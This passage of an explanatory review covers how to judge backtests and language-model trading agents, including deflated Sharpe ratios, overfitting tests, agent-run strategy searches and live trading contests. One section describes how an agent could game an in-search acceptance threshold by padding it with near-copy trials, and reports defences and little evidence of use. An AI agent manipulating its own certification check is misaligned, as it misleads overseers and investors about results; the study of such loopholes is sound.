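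A run can pass this check and still use information from the future. The replay reuses the model's original replies, so it can't detect whether they drew on the model's memory of the period being tested. It also reuses the original list of companies, so a 2020 backtest of the 56 companies that are large today would pass.

### A cheat that passes the corrections for luck

Statistical corrections can't replace this kind of checking. Gencay (2026) demonstrated this in *What survives honest evaluation?*, a study of strategies that language models discover, by testing a deliberate cheat that used the next day's return as its trading signal. The cheat traded American stocks with realistic costs, first on data from 2017–2021 and then on held-out data from 2022–2025.

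| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cheat | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Equal amounts of all stocks, held | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Random positions | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best that luck would produce in the same number of trials. The cheating strategy got the highest possible score, and Gencay reports that it also passed a separate test for overfitting, or fitting a strategy to accidents of past data. Both tests are meant to detect results that luck could explain, but this result came from leaked information. Held-out data did not help because it contained the same leak.

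A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any experienced investor suspicious, and Gencay advises treating a two-digit ratio as a sign of leaked information. Smaller leaks are harder to spot. If the cheat could see the future on only one trading day in 50, or about five days a year, and held cash on the others, its Sharpe ratio would be about 2, and it would look like a very good strategy.

Gencay prevents look-ahead by requiring the language model to assemble each strategy from an approved list of signals instead of writing its own code. The list leaves out the next day's return, and a signal that uses one day's prices can affect holdings only from the following day. This is much safer than a prompt that tells the model to avoid future information, because the model's code could still use it.

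But the approved list controls only what a strategy can calculate. The model that assembles the strategies, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, was presumably trained on text about the markets of 2017 to 2021 and might favour signals that worked then. The 453 companies also come from a current list and include only eight that left the market during the period. Gencay acknowledges this and argues that it makes the strategies look better, so it can't explain why none of the strategies the models found passed the tests. The same list of companies would be a serious weakness in a study that claimed to have found a profitable strategy.

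## How trying many strategies produces false discoveries

A backtest that uses no future information can still mislead if someone ran many backtests and kept the best. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) compares this to an email fraud. Suppose a swindler emails 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row. They may be ready to hand over their savings, because they don't know that the other 10,230 people each received a wrong forecast.

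A researcher who tries many strategies and publishes only the winner misleads people in the same way, though usually by accident. Every strategy, or version of a strategy, tested on the data during the search is a trial, and trials add up quickly. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) gives the example of a rule that buys on one fixed day of the month and sells on another. There are 435 ways to pick the two days, even before anyone picks the stocks or the period.

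Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of daily prices generated by a random walk, where no rule can have an expected profit. The versions differed in entry day, holding period, the loss that triggered an early exit, and whether they bought or shorted. The best version bought on the 11th trading day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the other 8,799 versions gave a probability of less than 1% that this version's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

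### The best score that luck produces

Suppose someone tries N strategies that all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If the trials are independent and their measured ratios follow a bell curve, the best of them has an expected ratio of about

√V · [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

V is the variance of the measured ratios across the trials, so √V is their standard deviation. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws from that curve fall below 2.33. e is about 2.718, and γ (gamma) is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

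With 100 trials, the first Φ⁻¹ term is 2.33, the level that one draw in 100 exceeds. The second is 2.68, the level that one draw in 272 exceeds. Their weighted average, with weights of 42% and 58%, is 2.53. In a one-year backtest, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so √V is also about 1 and the expected best ratio is about 2.53. Over four years, √V falls to about 0.5, which halves the expected best ratio.

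| Skill-less trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The approximation is good. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) reports 10,000 simulated searches of 100 trials each, in which the best ratio averaged 2.50. The formula does not work for a single trial, but the expected ratio in that case is zero.

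More data helps only if the number of trials is limited. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with two years of data, the best of just seven independent trials can be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. With five years of data, it takes 45 trials. The expected best Sharpe ratio rises slowly as trials are added, and is only about 1.5 times as high for 10,000 trials as for 100. But it never stops rising, so no Sharpe ratio is high enough to be convincing if the number of trials is unknown.

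The 1.27 from the random walk is about what you would expect from the best of 100 independent trials over four years, whereas the best of 8,800 would be about 1.9. The gap is probably because many of the versions overlapped, though one search can't establish that. For example, a rule that holds the stock for four days from the 11th and one that holds it for five cover mostly the same days, so trying both amounts to little more than one independent trial.

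There is some evidence of the same problem in exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like stocks. Many of these funds follow an index designed shortly before launch. Bailey and López de Prado cite a study of those launched in the United States from 1993 to 2014. The underlying strategies had average excess returns of about 5% a year in backtests before launch and about 0% afterwards. Picking the best of many possible indexes would produce this fall, although competition from other investors could also have removed some real profits.

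### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced a test that corrects for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

Φ[ (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²) ]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio of the chosen strategy, and SR₀ is the expected best ratio from the formula above. Both are per period, usually per day, not per year. T is the number of returns. γ₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. γ₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme returns are common. Φ turns the result into a probability.

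The numerator is the strategy's lead over the best lucky score, and the same lead counts for more in a longer record. The denominator grows if the returns include occasional large losses, because a few good years are weaker evidence for such a strategy.

The 2018 blog post gives an example of 100 trials whose yearly Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The best strategy has a ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The best ratio expected from luck alone is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79, which is 0.71 lower. Dividing this difference by √252, for the 252 trading days in a year, converts it to a daily figure of 0.045, and multiplying by √1,249 gives 1.58. The strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which makes the denominator 1.24. The deflated Sharpe ratio is therefore Φ(1.58/1.24), or 0.90, below the usual threshold of 0.95. It would have been 0.94 if the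 returns had followed a bell curve, and above 0.9999 if the strategy had been the only trial.

The result means that a strategy whose true ratio was 1.79 would score below 2.5 about 90% of the time. People usually read it more loosely, as the probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds SR₀. It doesn't show that the strategy has a 90% chance of making money, as the blog post concludes, because that probability would also depend on how common profitable strategies are.

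The result is sensitive to V. In their 2021 article, Bailey and López de Prado write that a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years stops being significant at the 95% level after three independent trials. This holds only if the trials' Sharpe ratios vary more than they would by luck alone. If luck is the only source of variation, V is 0.1 over ten years, and it takes nine trials to bring the deflated Sharpe ratio below 0.95.

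The article *Backtesting* proposes another way to correct for many trials, which is to raise the t-ratio that counts as significant. The t-ratio is an estimate divided by its standard error. For a Sharpe ratio, it is roughly the yearly ratio times the square root of the number of years. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of trials. After 100 trials on one year of data, a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 to pass this test, and about 4.2 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95.

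The best of 100 trials with no skill would score 4.2 or higher in fewer than one search in 500, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is a much stricter test than its 0.95 pass mark suggests. It allows for luck twice, first in the expected best score and then in the margin of error around that score.

These calculations depend on a complete count of the trials. If a researcher tries 1,000 strategies over one year but reports only 10, the best result expected from luck appears to be 1.6 instead of 3.3. The count should also include versions the researcher tried on the same data in earlier projects, which are easy to forget. The formula assumes that the trials are independent. It also can't detect leaked information, which is how the planted cheat in the previous section scored 1.00.

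### The probability of backtest overfitting

A second method checks whether strategies that win on one part of the data also do well on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, start with every trial's daily profits and losses. They cut the period into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16. They choose half of the blocks, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on them, and record how it ranks among all the strategies on the other half. They repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks (12,870 ways with 16 blocks). The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner ranks in the bottom half of all strategies on the other blocks.

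Here is a small example with four strategies and four blocks, using total profit in dollars instead of the Sharpe ratio.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| B | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An ordinary backtest would choose A, which made the most money. To test that method, we can choose the best strategy on two of the four blocks and see how it ranks on the other two, which gives six possible splits. A makes the most on blocks 1 and 2, $8, but loses $2 on blocks 3 and 4 and ranks third. If we choose on blocks 3 and 4 instead, the best strategy is C, which makes $4 there but loses $6 on blocks 1 and 2 and ranks last. The chosen strategy also ranks in the bottom half in the other four splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 100%. A made all its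 money in a single block, while D, the only strategy that made money in every block, is never chosen.

If no strategy has skill, the probability of overfitting should average about 50%, because a lucky winner is equally likely to rank in either half. Bailey and colleagues applied the method to the 8,800 monthly rules on the random walk and got 55%. They then made a second random price series with higher returns on the first five trading days of each month. The best rule on this series bought on the first trading day and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from pure luck. But the probability of overfitting fell to 13%, so the method distinguished the two cases much better than the Sharpe ratios did.

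The method doesn't need a formula for the effect of luck, and it handles correlated trials better because it uses the returns directly. But it compares strategies only with each other. The estimated probability of overfitting can therefore be low even when every strategy loses money, if the same one reliably loses least. It will be high when all the strategies are equally skilled, because the winner will change from split to split. Leaving out failed trials distorts the ranks, as does adding strategies so bad that any winner would beat them.

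Bailey and colleagues also warn against searching for a strategy with a low probability of overfitting, because the search would then overfit that measure too. They add that if a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, only its final results should be used to calculate this probability. AI agents often search this way and may produce only one final result, which makes the calculation difficult to apply to them.

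Held-out data avoids many of these problems the first time someone uses it. But anyone who tests 100 strategies on the held-out data and reports the best has made that data part of the search. Even someone who tests only one strategy may already know which kinds did well in those years.

### Agents that run their own backtests

A person who runs backtests by hand has at least a rough idea of how many they have run. An AI agent can propose a strategy, test it, read the result and try again many times before anyone sees a result. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gencay, 2026) reports searches run with language models, in which 100 candidates cost about $1.80 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $6.80 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each search took about 30 to 80 minutes. Someone who dislikes the result and runs the agent again adds another 100 trials, probably without thinking of them as trials.

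In his August 2026 study with the planted cheat, Gencay also logged every trial an agent made and used the total number of trials to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. The agent used the same 453 American stocks and the same two periods, searching for strategies on the first and being tested on the second. Trading costs included commissions, spreads, the effect of the agent's orders on prices, and fees for borrowing shares.

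GPT-4.1 produced 99 valid strategies out of 100. The best one traded against recent price moves, accounting for unusual trading volume, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the search data, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. The best Sharpe ratio expected from luck across the 102 logged trials was 1.21. The strategy exceeded that by 0.48, which over five years is 0.48 × √5, or 1.07 standard errors, and gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86.

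| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 candidates, GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | +4.7% | 0.86 |
| Best of 100 candidates, Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.33 | −29% | 0.18 |
| Winners of five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 | 0.59 to 0.70 | +26% to +33% | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Equal amounts of all stocks, held | 0.60 | +40.8% | 0.99 |

The test correctly rejected the strategy with a ratio of 1.69, which made almost nothing afterwards. The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, too low to suggest a problem, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner kept beating them on the other half of the data even though it wasn't very good.

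Gencay counted holding all the stocks as a single trial because nobody had searched for that strategy, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.99. When he used the agent's count of 102 trials instead, the ratio fell to 0.45, although the returns were the same. The ratio depends on how many strategies were tried as well as on the returns, so nobody can calculate it from a trading record alone.

Gencay also ran the agent on 39 exchange-traded funds that hold stocks, bonds, gold, currencies and other assets, using 2007 to 2016 for the search and 2017 to 2025 for the test. A strategy passed if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in the test period was entirely above zero. Holding the S&P 500 fund passed with a ratio of 0.85, and holding equal amounts of all 39 funds passed with 0.71. The agent's best strategy had a ratio of 0.37 on the search data but −0.23 in the test period, when it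 lost 21%. This time there was a warning sign before anyone opened the test data, because the probability of backtest overfitting was 80%.

The passive holdings show that the tests don't reject everything, but these holdings are an easy case. Stocks and gold did very well in the nine test years, and the holdings were not picked by searching through many strategies. Random positions in the same 39 funds also made 23% over those years, so a profit on held-out data is not enough to show skill.

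### A threshold inside the search

The August study corrected for luck after the search finished. In the November sequel, Gencay built the correction into the search. After each trial, the system recalculates the best score expected from luck, using the number of trials so far and the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The agent can accept a new strategy only if it beats both the previous best and this threshold. At the end, the system checks the accepted strategy against the final threshold. If the strategy fails, the system reports that it found none it could certify.

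This creates a loophole, because the agent's own trials determine the threshold. Suppose the first 30 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is then 1.04, and a strategy that scores 0.9 fails. Now the agent adds 30 strategies that all score exactly the average of the first 30. The larger number of trials would raise the threshold by itself, but the new scores also lower the standard deviation to 0.35. The threshold falls to 0.82, and the strategy that scored 0.9 passes without any new evidence about it.

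Gencay shows that one additional average trial changes the threshold by a proportion of about

−(1/2N)(1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative once there are at least three trials. He also replayed 12 recorded sequences of real trials with 30 near-average copies inserted into each, and the threshold fell by a median of 0.18.

He proposes two defences. The first sets a minimum variance before the search begins, which reduced the median fall to 0.05. The second lets the threshold rise but never fall, which eliminated the effect. But an unusual candidate can then raise the threshold permanently, so an agent that already has a good strategy may do better by making dull copies than by exploring.

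There is little evidence that the models used the loophole. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, a median of 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not see the threshold and 64% when the threshold could not fall. With only three searches per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Gencay ran 53 searches with the two models, on the stocks, the funds and a set of company accounts. Of the 37 searches with the threshold, only one certified a strategy. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy, because they had no rule for rejecting their best candidate. The 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio on held-out data included zero for every strategy in the study. The certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

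The November threshold was also easier to pass than the August test because it required only a score above the expected best from luck, with no added margin of error. The August strategy that scored 1.69 against 1.21 would have passed, even though it later made almost nothing. Failing this easier test 36 times out of 37 is therefore fairly good evidence that the searches found no strong strategies.

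The threshold can also save money by ending searches early. In three searches, the system stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Each search cost about 10 cents and ended after eight or nine trials without certifying anything.

Many of the candidates were also similar to one another. The returns of about 100 trials were equivalent to those of only 6 to 8 independent trials by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Counting each near-copy as a full trial makes the threshold too high, but the near-copies' similar scores reduce the variance, which lowers the threshold. A set of 100 identical strategies would have zero variance and therefore a threshold of zero.

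Gencay calculates that using an estimate of the number of independent trials, which would seem fairer, would lower the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. He keeps the full count because an agent could manipulate the estimate by adding copies of trials. The copies would reduce both the estimate and the variance, so the threshold would fall even faster.

### Whether the corrections reject real skill

Corrections this strict will reject many strategies that have some skill. Suppose a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is one of 100 tried on five years of data, and the others differ only by luck. The best ratio expected from luck alone is 1.13, so the strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.87 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. It would score that high about once in 400 attempts. If it had been the only trial, it would have needed only 0.74, and its chance of passing would have been about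 38%. The other method can also reject real effects. Bailey and colleagues mention 5% as a customary limit for the probability of overfitting, but their own example with a real monthly effect has a probability of 13%, so it would fail.

The five strategies that made 26% to 33% on held-out data are the obvious candidates for skill that the corrections missed. Their low deflated ratios reflect only the search data, because the formula doesn't include later profits. Those profits can be tested separately, without correcting for the number of trials, because the agent never saw the held-out data. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over four years is 0.5, so a strategy with no skill would do as well as the weakest of the five about one time in eight, and as well as the strongest about one time in twelve. The profits are encouraging, but they would fall short of the usual 5% standard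 even if each strategy had been the only one the agent tried.

The five also don't count as separate successes, because they all traded on sudden increases in volatility, in the same stocks and the same years, and three were nearly identical. Holding all the stocks made more money in those years, with a similar Sharpe ratio.

If skill is rare, a looser standard would pass far more lucky strategies than skilled ones. Suppose 10 strategies out of 1,000 have a true ratio of 0.6 and the rest have a true ratio of zero. An ordinary 5% test on five years of data would pass about four of the skilled strategies and 50 of the others. Anyone who invested in all the strategies that passed would mostly hold ones that had only been lucky. Someone who only wants a list of ideas to test on new data might reasonably accept those odds.

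Gencay never tested whether a strategy with a known advantage would pass the threshold in the November study, so how often the threshold rejects real skill is unknown. His confidence intervals extend about 0.9 in each direction, so they rule out only large advantages. "Nothing certified" therefore means that the search produced too little evidence to certify a strategy, and a modest advantage could still exist.

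A researcher with a good idea can avoid most of the penalty by testing only that idea. In the August study, Gencay tested his own gold-trading system this way, counting it as a single trial. The system made 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when holding gold returned 257%. The count of one may be too low, since it leaves out any versions he tried while developing the system.

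## How to tell skill from luck and from a rising market

A trading strategy can profit from luck, or from owning stocks while the whole market rises, even if someone chose it in advance, tested it once on data with no information leaked from the future, and reported the result whatever it was. A longer record reduces the role of luck but doesn't correct for a rising market, because a strategy that merely owns stocks looks more reliable the longer the rise lasts.

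### The length of a fair test

By the usual 5% standard, a result is significant if a strategy with no merit would produce a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. For a positive Sharpe ratio, this means at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The standard error after y years is about 1/√y, so the measured ratio has to be at least about 1.96/√y.

A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has an expected result of two standard errors after 16 years. But its measured ratio is as likely to fall below the true one as above it, so it would pass only about half the time. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. A draw from a bell curve falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 20% of the time, so the true ratio, S, has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

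S = (1.96 + 0.84)/√y, or y = (2.8/S)²

| True Sharpe ratio | Years of data for 80% power | Chance of passing after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 7% |
| 1 | 8 | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 52% |

Testing only for a positive result, not a negative one, shortens these periods by about a fifth, but they are still long. Holding all the stocks in Gencay's August study gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over four years. If that was the true ratio, reliably showing that the stocks beat cash would take about 22 years of data.

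Short tests also overstate the performance of the strategies that pass. After one year, a measured Sharpe ratio must be at least 1.96 to be significant, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 can pass only if its measured ratio is about four times too high. Anyone who invests because of that result will probably earn less than they expect, even though the strategy works.

The formula doesn't overstate the uncertainty. Wang resampled the daily returns of 26 runs in rta-bench-1, each lasting about a year, and got a median 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio that was 3.9 wide. For one year, the formula gives 2 × 1.96, which is also about 3.9.

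### Exposure and alpha

Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a known style of stock, and alpha is the part left over. The standard way to separate them is to fit an equation to the daily returns:

R = α + β₁M + β₂Z + β₃G + β₄W + error

R is the strategy's return above the risk-free rate, and M is the market's. Z is the return of small companies minus the market's, and G is the return of growth stocks minus the market's. W measures momentum, the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each β is the strategy's exposure to one factor. A β₁ of 1.2 means that the strategy tends to gain 1.2% when the market gains 1% and the other three factors don't move. α is the average return that the exposures don't explain.

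For example, suppose in one year the risk-free rate is 4%, the index returns 10% and growth stocks return 15%. A fund has a market exposure of 1.2, a growth exposure of 0.6 and no other exposures. The index beat the risk-free rate by 6 points, so the market contributes 1.2 × 6%, or 7.2%. Growth stocks beat the index by 5 points, so growth contributes 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. Adding the risk-free 4%, the fund returns 14.2% and beats the index by 4.2 points, but its alpha is zero. An investor with $100 could have got the same return by borrowing $20 at the risk-free rate and putting $60 into an index fund and $60 into a growth fund. If the index falls 10% and growth stocks fall 20% the next year, the fund and the investor both lose 18.8%.

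A fund can also have a positive alpha while trailing the index. In the first of those years, a fund with a market exposure of 0.3 and no other exposures has an expected return of 5.8%. If it returns 8.8%, it has made less than the index but has an alpha of 3%.

Wang applied this equation to 91 runs of six language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The market factor was SPY, the S&P 500 fund, and the growth factor was the Nasdaq 100 index minus SPY. Each agent started with $100,000 and made its decisions after every fifth trading day. It could hold up to ten stocks but could not borrow or short, and it paid trading costs. The table covers the blind runs, in which the models did not receive the companies' names or the dates.

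| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of each model, lowest to highest | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Agents' average share of money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, mostly by holding less stock. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat it by 20 points that year with only four trades and a market exposure of 0.01, which means it had hardly invested. Holding less stock cost the models money in 2026.

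No run, blind or named, had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the return when Wang summed the absolute values of its parts. A single run could have reflected real skill and still failed the significance test, because the typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so only an alpha above about 14% would have been significant. A model with a true alpha of 5%, which would be very good for a professional fund manager, would have passed about one time in ten.

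If the 91 runs had been independent, luck alone should have made four or five of them look significant. None did, probably because they all traded the same stocks in the same three years and so shared much of their luck.

The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This makes a useful average alpha unlikely, though the interval may be too narrow because it treats different models in the same year as independent.

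Alpha from this equation also includes the effect of timing, because the equation gives each run one fixed market exposure. The agents timed the market badly in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over. Their negative alphas for that year may come from selling in the crash as much as from choosing poor stocks.

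The trend-following rule in the table made more money than any agent in 2026 and 2020. This counts against the agents, but the rule was also the best of five simple rules that Wang tried. Another of the five, which bought stocks when they rose above their 20-day high, lost 6.5% in 2026. Wang reports no alpha for the rules, so the trend rule's profit is no better evidence of skill than an agent's would be.

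### Comparison with random choices

A year gives one return but can contain hundreds of trades, so judging the trades separately uses more of the evidence, provided the comparison is fair. In the 91 runs, the stocks that the agents bought beat SPY by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, 2.8 standard errors above zero. This doesn't show skill, because the stocks that the agents sold also beat SPY, by 0.94%. Both groups did well because the benchmark's list consists of companies that are large today.

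To remove this advantage, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade. If an agent bought a bank stock on 3 March, the substitute was another financial stock bought the same day. Wang repeated this 1,000 times for every run and counted how many random versions the agent's average decision beat. An agent that beats 540 of them is at the 54th percentile. The substitutes come from the same list as the agent's own choices, so hindsight in how the list was chosen helps both.

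Without skill, the runs should average the 50th percentile, and they averaged the 54th. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 3 points, so chance could easily produce the difference. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Luck alone would put between four and five at each end. A demonstration that showed only some of the top seven could have made the AI look skilled.

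An agent might also be skilful at picking sectors. Wang also replaced each portfolio's holdings with substitutes, keeping the daily weights. The agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile against substitutes from the same sector and the 55th against substitutes from any sector, so choosing sectors may have helped slightly. None of these comparisons tests skill at choosing when to be in the market, because the substitutes are invested on the same days as the agent.

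Another way to test for skill is to remove the information the agents supposedly trade on. The five models that traded more than a few times all preferred stocks with positive news, but the news score in their instructions had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' return relative to SPY. Wang then ran two of the models without headlines. Their returns changed by −0.3 points on average over 18 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving each stock another company's headlines changed returns by −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1. These tests detected no effect of the headlines on the agents' profits, though the headlines may have added a few points a year.

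All six models were small or mid-size, and the agents called them once per decision, without tools or long memory. A stronger model of late 2026 that could do its own research might behave quite differently. Wang also tested only very large companies, whose prices probably adjust to news faster than those of small ones. The results are good evidence against skill in these agents, but they don't rule out skill in other language models.

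### How much identical agents differ

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can trade differently each time it runs. Two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so ranking models by one run each would often put them in the wrong order.

The seed in rta-bench-1 fixes the false names given to the stocks but not the model's random choices, so even reruns with the same seed differed, by 5.4 points on average, although small changes to the code may have contributed. In one pair of blind runs on the 2026 market, GPT-5.6 Luna made 1.5% in the first and 16.1% in the second. Someone who had done only the second run could have truthfully reported that the model beat SPY by four points.

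Repeating the runs helps to rank models. If results follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Detecting a true gap of 5 points between two models with 80% power would take about 13 runs of each model, and a gap of 2 points would take about 83. But while a thousand runs on the 2026 market could measure precisely how well an agent did that year, they would not show how it would do in another.

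Wang's experiments with instructions show how trading results can mislead. In a pilot study, three models traded a list of nine stocks and index funds, with and without four added risk rules, such as selling any stock that fell 8% below its purchase price. Returns averaged 7.3 percentage points higher with the rules, and were higher in eight of nine pairs of runs. A second study used the same rules and list, but ran only one of the models, twice in each period with different random seeds. Returns were 7.5 points lower with the rules.

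The confidence intervals for both studies include zero, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. In the second study the rules reduced the share of money in stocks by 28 points. They gained 12.6 points in the bear market of 2022 and lost 25.5 in the rebound of 2020, so their apparent skill depended mainly on whether the market was falling or rising.

### Live trading with real money

Live trading avoids look-ahead but produces only one history, usually a short one. The best-known example is Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the AI company Nof1. For the first season, which lasted 17 days from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money.

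The models bet on whether the prices of six cryptocurrencies would rise or fall, using contracts called perpetual futures. They could use leverage to take positions larger than their accounts. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and other figures, but no news, and decided whether to trade. Nof1 writes in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that each model had "a single goal: maximize PnL", meaning profit and loss. The contest therefore can't show whether an agent would seek profit without being told to.

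Two models made money and four lost heavily, but the published balances differ between sources. One column below shows the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted, as given in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other comes from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

| Model | Balance posted by Nof1's founder | Balance from Protos' figures |
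|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which fits Protos' figure. Nobody seems to have explained why the founder's balances differ from Protos' figures. His balances are higher for two of the losing models and lower for the other two, so a missing fee can't fully explain the difference. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%.

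Leverage greatly magnified the results. On 19 October, Claude had about $10,300 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000. Bitcoin rose 2.8% over the next 16 hours, the position closed automatically at its target, and the account gained about 18% before fees. Without the stop-loss Claude had set, an equal fall would have lost as much. Claude reviewed the position 443 times during those hours and kept it each time, but together these decisions provide only as much evidence as a single bet.

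On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a trader that made random decisions on the same six cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random trader did as well as the leading model in about 10% of cases. If each of six independent random traders had a 10% chance, at least one would do as well 47% of the time. Most of the gains had disappeared a week later, and Ross concluded that none of the final results was better than random trading.

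The winner's final profit of 22% in 17 days is very weak evidence of skill. Over such a short period, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 4.6, so even a model chosen in advance would need a ratio above 9 for its result to be statistically significant. Detecting a true ratio of 2 with 80% power would take 42 contests of this length. Nof1 acknowledged that early successes might be luck and listed the short period and small samples among the contest's flaws.

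Losses of this size are also weak evidence that the models were bad at predicting prices, because fees caused part of them. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its loss by Protos' figures. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and would have made about $3,900 without them. But avoiding unnecessary trades is also part of trading well.

The next contests used American stocks. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, gives 20 November to 3 December 2025 as the dates of the official part of "season 1.5" and lists eight models. A Bloomberg report published by ThinkAdvisor in 2026 describes four two-week contests among eight models, with $10,000 per model in each contest. One tested defensive trading, another allowed high leverage, and a third let the models see how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 results were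 profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money.

The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the contest where it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. If each trade had cost 0.05% of the account, Grok's trades would have used up about 8% of its money and Qwen's about half. The actual costs may have been quite different, but an agent that trades as often as Qwen needs a large advantage to break even.

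When the Bloomberg report appeared, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and use more data. Azhang said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software around them to have a chance. His company sells a system for building trading agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but his contests do support his first claim.

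### Live tests that report success

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *When Agents Trade*. They found that language-model agents can trade profitably in real time and "consistently outperform simple buy & hold strategies". They introduced Agent Market Arena, which tests agents on live prices and daily news summaries. They tried four agent designs, each with five language models, and every combination traded Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025.

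The test's strengths are that it rules out look-ahead by design, includes a company whose share price fell, and compares every result with holding the asset. Separating the agent's design from the language model inside it is also a good idea, because most contests change only the model.

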